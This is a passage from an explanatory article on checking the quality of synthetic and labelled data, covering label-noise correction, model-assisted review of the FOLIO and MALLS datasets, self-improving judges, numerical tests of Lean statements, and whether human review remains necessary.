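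The problem is worst in clean data, which has so many valid items that mistakes on a few of them can outnumber a large share of the invalid items. In a batch with 60% valid items, the same labelling errors would raise the measured f only to 16%. But if a developer measured the gate on the clean batch and used the result to correct the pass rate of the 60% batch, they would estimate that only 34% of that second batch was valid.

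If the human error rates are known, Choi and colleagues show how to undo the damage. Let a be the share of valid items that people accept, and b the share of invalid items that they accept. Then

share that both accept = a·sθ + b·f(1 − θ)

share that only the judge accepts = (1 − a)·sθ + (1 − b)·f(1 − θ)

The developer can solve for sθ and f(1 − θ) from the two observed shares, as long as a and b differ. The share of items that people accept gives θ in the same way. Dividing sθ by θ gives s, and dividing f(1 − θ) by 1 − θ gives f.

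This requires good estimates of a and b, and it assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. If they overlook the same faults, the judge will look better than it is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) calculates best and worst cases for a similar problem, in which the faulty reference labels come from a model. By the same reasoning, the measured f in the example above could be anywhere from 3%, if the mistakes overlap as much as possible, to 46%, if they never overlap.

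### What a second look can repair

Labelling items more than once reduces random errors. If three people each mislabel 5% of the items independently, their majority is wrong on 0.7%, and the gate's measured f falls from 43% to 17%. It takes fewer labels to have a second person recheck only the items that the first rejected, and to count an item as invalid only if both reject it. This adds about 12% to the number of labels and lowers the measured f to 13%, close to the true 10%.

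Collecting more labels can't correct a mistake that all the labellers make, or settle what an ambiguous sentence means. The reviewers considered 51% of the MALLS sentences ambiguous, often because "if" could also mean "if and only if". More votes would show which reading is popular, but someone still has to set a rule for which reading to use. Brunello and colleagues chose one reading for each common ambiguity and marked the affected items.

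They also used models to direct people to doubtful items. A model read each sentence and its formula and answered "yes", "no" or "?". Unless the answer was "yes", it also proposed a new formula. Reviewers would start with items whose answers the program could not read, then check the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. With Gemma 4 as the model, reaching 90% accuracy required reviewing about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Reaching it by reviewing the original items in random order would have required checking 76% of either dataset.

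These figures come from a simulation that assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake, but the two real reviewers initially disagreed about 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of the MALLS ones. Much of the improvement also came from the model's proposals. Reviewing 5 of 100 MALLS items can fix at most 5, so the proposals must have raised accuracy from 58% to at least 85% before any human review.

About half the items received a "yes", and more than 97% of those were correct. Brunello and colleagues warn that keeping only these items might discard the hardest examples. The approach also depends on the model rarely rejecting a correct formula, so they advise checking this on a small calibration set for each new dataset or model.

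A more careful human review found the errors in FOLIO and MALLS, so these errors are a stronger argument against hasty human checks than against human checks in general.

### A judge trained on deliberately damaged answers

Careful review is expensive, so references that need no human labels are attractive. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 11B, which can read both images and text, to judge answers about images. They used no human preference labels.

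For captions and other long answers, the model wrote a response and a version with deliberate errors, such as a wrong number or colour. The original response was better by construction. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. If at least five answers matched, the most common answer was labelled better and a randomly chosen different answer was labelled worse. These labels are less certain because the most common answer can be wrong.

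The judge then compared each pair in both orders. Lin and colleagues kept its reasoning only when it chose the better response both times, and trained the next version on that reasoning. Over four rounds, the judge's score on the VL-RewardBench benchmark rose from 0.383 to 0.538, though it dipped in the third round. The final score was close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) and a Llama model eight times the judge's size (0.539), but below GPT-4o's (0.624). On a second benchmark, the judge's score rose only from 0.499 to 0.539.

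Chen and Pan's image judge gained little from training on its own labels. The damaged answers are different because their labels, which mark the version with added errors, do not come from the judge's verdicts.

The direct human check was a blind comparison of only 20 examples. The reasoning from later rounds was judged better in 11 and the early reasoning in 2. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how often the later reasoning is wrong.

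The benchmarks also relied on human judgment, since they include labels that people wrote or verified. Lin and colleagues used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. The judge's safety score barely improved (0.317 to 0.329), probably because none of the planted errors involved harmful content. A developer who tested the judge only on planted errors would have missed this lack of progress on safety.

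Another limitation for an acceptance gate is that the original response may also be invalid, even though it is better than its damaged copy.

### Mathematical statements that a computer can test

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a statement is well formed, but not that it means what its author intended. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the best system's translations, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. People reviewed all 67 of that system's translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and agreed with the judges on 54.

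Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, added a numerical test that turns a Lean statement into a calculation, tries values from the range the statement covers, and checks whether the claim holds. They ran it on statements released by Zhang and colleagues. It flagged 76, of which 35 were already labelled "incorrect". Experts reviewed the other 41, all labelled "correct", and found a defect in every one.

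Those 41 mistaken labels came from GPT-5.2, not from people. It had scored each translation at least 9 out of 10. Most of the defects were in the textbook statements, so many of the translations may have been faithful to a false statement. GPT-5.2 had compared each translation with its source but had not checked whether the source was true.

According to one of these statements, for every suitable function there is a constant C such that the error of a certain series, cut off after the m-th power of z, is at most C|z|<sup>m+1</sup>. For the function e<sup>z</sup> and m = 1, the error is |z|, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². C must then be at least 1/|z|, which grows without bound as z approaches zero, so no constant works. None of the model-based checks that Mei and Douglas compared flagged the statement.

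The test works only for statements that a computer can evaluate at particular points, and it misses any error that the chosen points don't expose. It can also apply a definition incorrectly, which caused 4 false alarms among its 12 flags on a dataset from research projects. It cost about $0.20 per statement, compared with $0.04 for a verdict from GPT-5.5. A separate test for empty or self-contradictory statements was much less precise, and 10 of its 11 flags on the statements labelled "correct" were false alarms.

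Experts still had to decide which flags were real. Zhang and colleagues partly replaced the experts with models. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled. When two human reviewers agreed, the models matched them at least as often as the third reviewer did. The models then reviewed rejections that nobody had labelled.

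That review suggested that GPT-5.2 had become a poor judge of newer models. Only 4 of its 54 rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were for actual translation errors. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, which is a reason for caution. However, Lean proved that the two translations were equivalent in nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, and this evidence does not depend on Opus's opinion.

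### Which kinds of data have such tests

Text that a generator wrote from a particular document also has an outside reference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stored the source passage with each item so that a gate could check the item's claims against it. On 3,507 labelled dialogue responses, the largest judge reached an F1 score of 0.614 with this method, compared with 0.590 when it had to search for the passage and 0.184 when it scored general quality without one. The original passage helps, but 0.614 is still mediocre. This check is also less objective than running a calculation, because a model does the comparing.

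The source check also can't replace the quality check. When the largest judge was used for both checks on the generated data, only 28% to 32% of the items rejected by at least one check were rejected by both.

Similar tests exist for several other kinds of data, though each leaves something out:

| Kind of data | Available test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Run them on test cases | Behaviour that no test case covers |
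| Database queries | Compare results with a trusted query | Different queries that happen to give the same result |
| Questions with a known short answer | Compare the final answers | Faulty steps that lead to the right answer |
| Formal proofs | Run a proof assistant | A theorem that says something unintended |
| Formulas | Substitute numbers | Errors at values nobody tried |
| Text written from a source | Check each claim against the source | Poor questions, or errors in the source |
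| Advice, explanations, tone | No complete test | Most of what matters |

For the first five kinds, a test can settle many items more reliably and cheaply than a person can. Developers mostly use model judges for what these tests don't cover, where human labels are much harder to replace.

### Cleaner data and better models

Even a perfect check might not be worth doing if cleaner data doesn't produce better models. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compared five ways of selecting synthetic examples in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Each language had two tasks, classifying news stories by topic and short texts by sentiment, which gave eight combinations of language and task.

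In each combination, a generator wrote up to three candidates for each of 64 trusted examples. Each selector chose 64 candidates from the same pool. Those candidates and the 64 trusted examples formed the training set for a small language model. The table gives averages over the eight combinations. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the possible labels.

| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Macro-F1 of trained model |
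|---|---|---|
| First 64 candidates (naive) | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality score (AlpaGasus-style) | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety (DEITA-style) | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Fixed limits, then random choice (CoSDA-EQ) | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Fixed limits, then a combined score (CoSDA-V2) | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The set with the most labels judged correct did no better than the first 64 candidates, and two other filtered sets did worse. Within each combination, the rank correlation between judged correctness and Macro-F1 averaged only 0.04.

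This is a fair warning against assuming that a higher audit score means better training data, but the evidence is weak. Ha Xuan and colleagues ran each comparison only once, and the scores are very low. On a task with three equally common labels, a model that always gave the same answer would have a Macro-F1 of 0.167. In three of the eight combinations, most of the trained models had nearly identical scores and seem to have learned almost nothing. Without those three, the correlation between the selectors' average correctness and their Macro-F1 was 0.50, but five selectors are too few for that correlation to mean much. The gap in judged correctness between the top two selectors is also less than one example in 64.

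More importantly, the audit relied on a Qwen model to decide which labels were correct, and no speakers of the four languages checked its decisions. The results could mean that correct labels matter little for training, or that the judge was bad at recognising them. Having speakers check a sample of the labels would have helped to distinguish these explanations, so the study gives little reason to skip that step.

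When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on their data, filtering raised a measure of word overlap with reference answers by 0.016 for the smallest generator, but by only 0.003 for the two larger ones. Without filtering, replacing the smallest generator with the largest raised the measure by 0.051. If the generator is already good, a developer may gain more from a better generator than from a better filter.

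By contrast, Nahum and colleagues improved trained models by up to 4% when they removed or reversed training labels that contradicted their panel of models' high-confidence answers. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help. The filter described in the first section, for agents that delegate work, also clearly improved training. Filtering therefore helps in some cases, and it probably helps most when errors are common and the filter can find them.

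The objection is much weaker for test data, because a wrong answer key directly distorts the result. Errors in the FOLIO and MALLS answer keys made a model's measured accuracy up to 23 points too low.

### Whether people have to look at the data

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems meant to serve people will always need human judgment. The paper uses "anchor" to mean any point where outside information or human authority enters a system, a much broader sense than in "anchor set".

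Suppose two situations leave identical records inside a system, but the system is meeting its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record will not help. For example, a made-up reference in a bibliography can look exactly like a real one, and telling them apart requires a search outside the document.

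An acceptance gate's pass rate has the same limitation. As in the study of student programs, a lenient gate can accept the same share of a weak batch as a stricter gate accepts of a better one. A database, a test case or a source document can supply the missing information instead of a person.

Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must set the goal and decide when to change it, while machines can do the checking once someone has validated them. For work that a machine can fully verify, such as proof checking, they would apply human judgment to the specification and almost none during operation. For work that a machine can only partly verify, such as classification, they recommend regular audits of samples.

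Their central claim therefore requires people to decide the criteria, but it does not by itself require them to label samples of the data. The need for labeled samples depends on whether, in practice, written criteria are enough to make a judge decide as their writers intended.

The evidence so far suggests that criteria written in advance often miss problems. The text-to-SQL judge applied a rule that nobody had written, Netflix's reviewers found faults that the guidelines did not cover, and Shankar and colleagues' participants revised their criteria as they read. Even in mathematics, a criterion that required faithful translation let through false statements from textbooks. People might have noticed these problems without random samples, as the analysts who read the flagged SQL queries did, but someone had to read actual items.

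The need for human checks should shrink as tests and models improve. On some tasks, letting people overrule a model may even become harmful. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. If a model labels some kind of item more accurately than the available annotators, their corrections could make the data worse. To find out whether the model is more accurate, a developer has to compare its labels and the annotators' with a more reliable reference, either a mechanical test or a sample that experts have labelled with unusual care.
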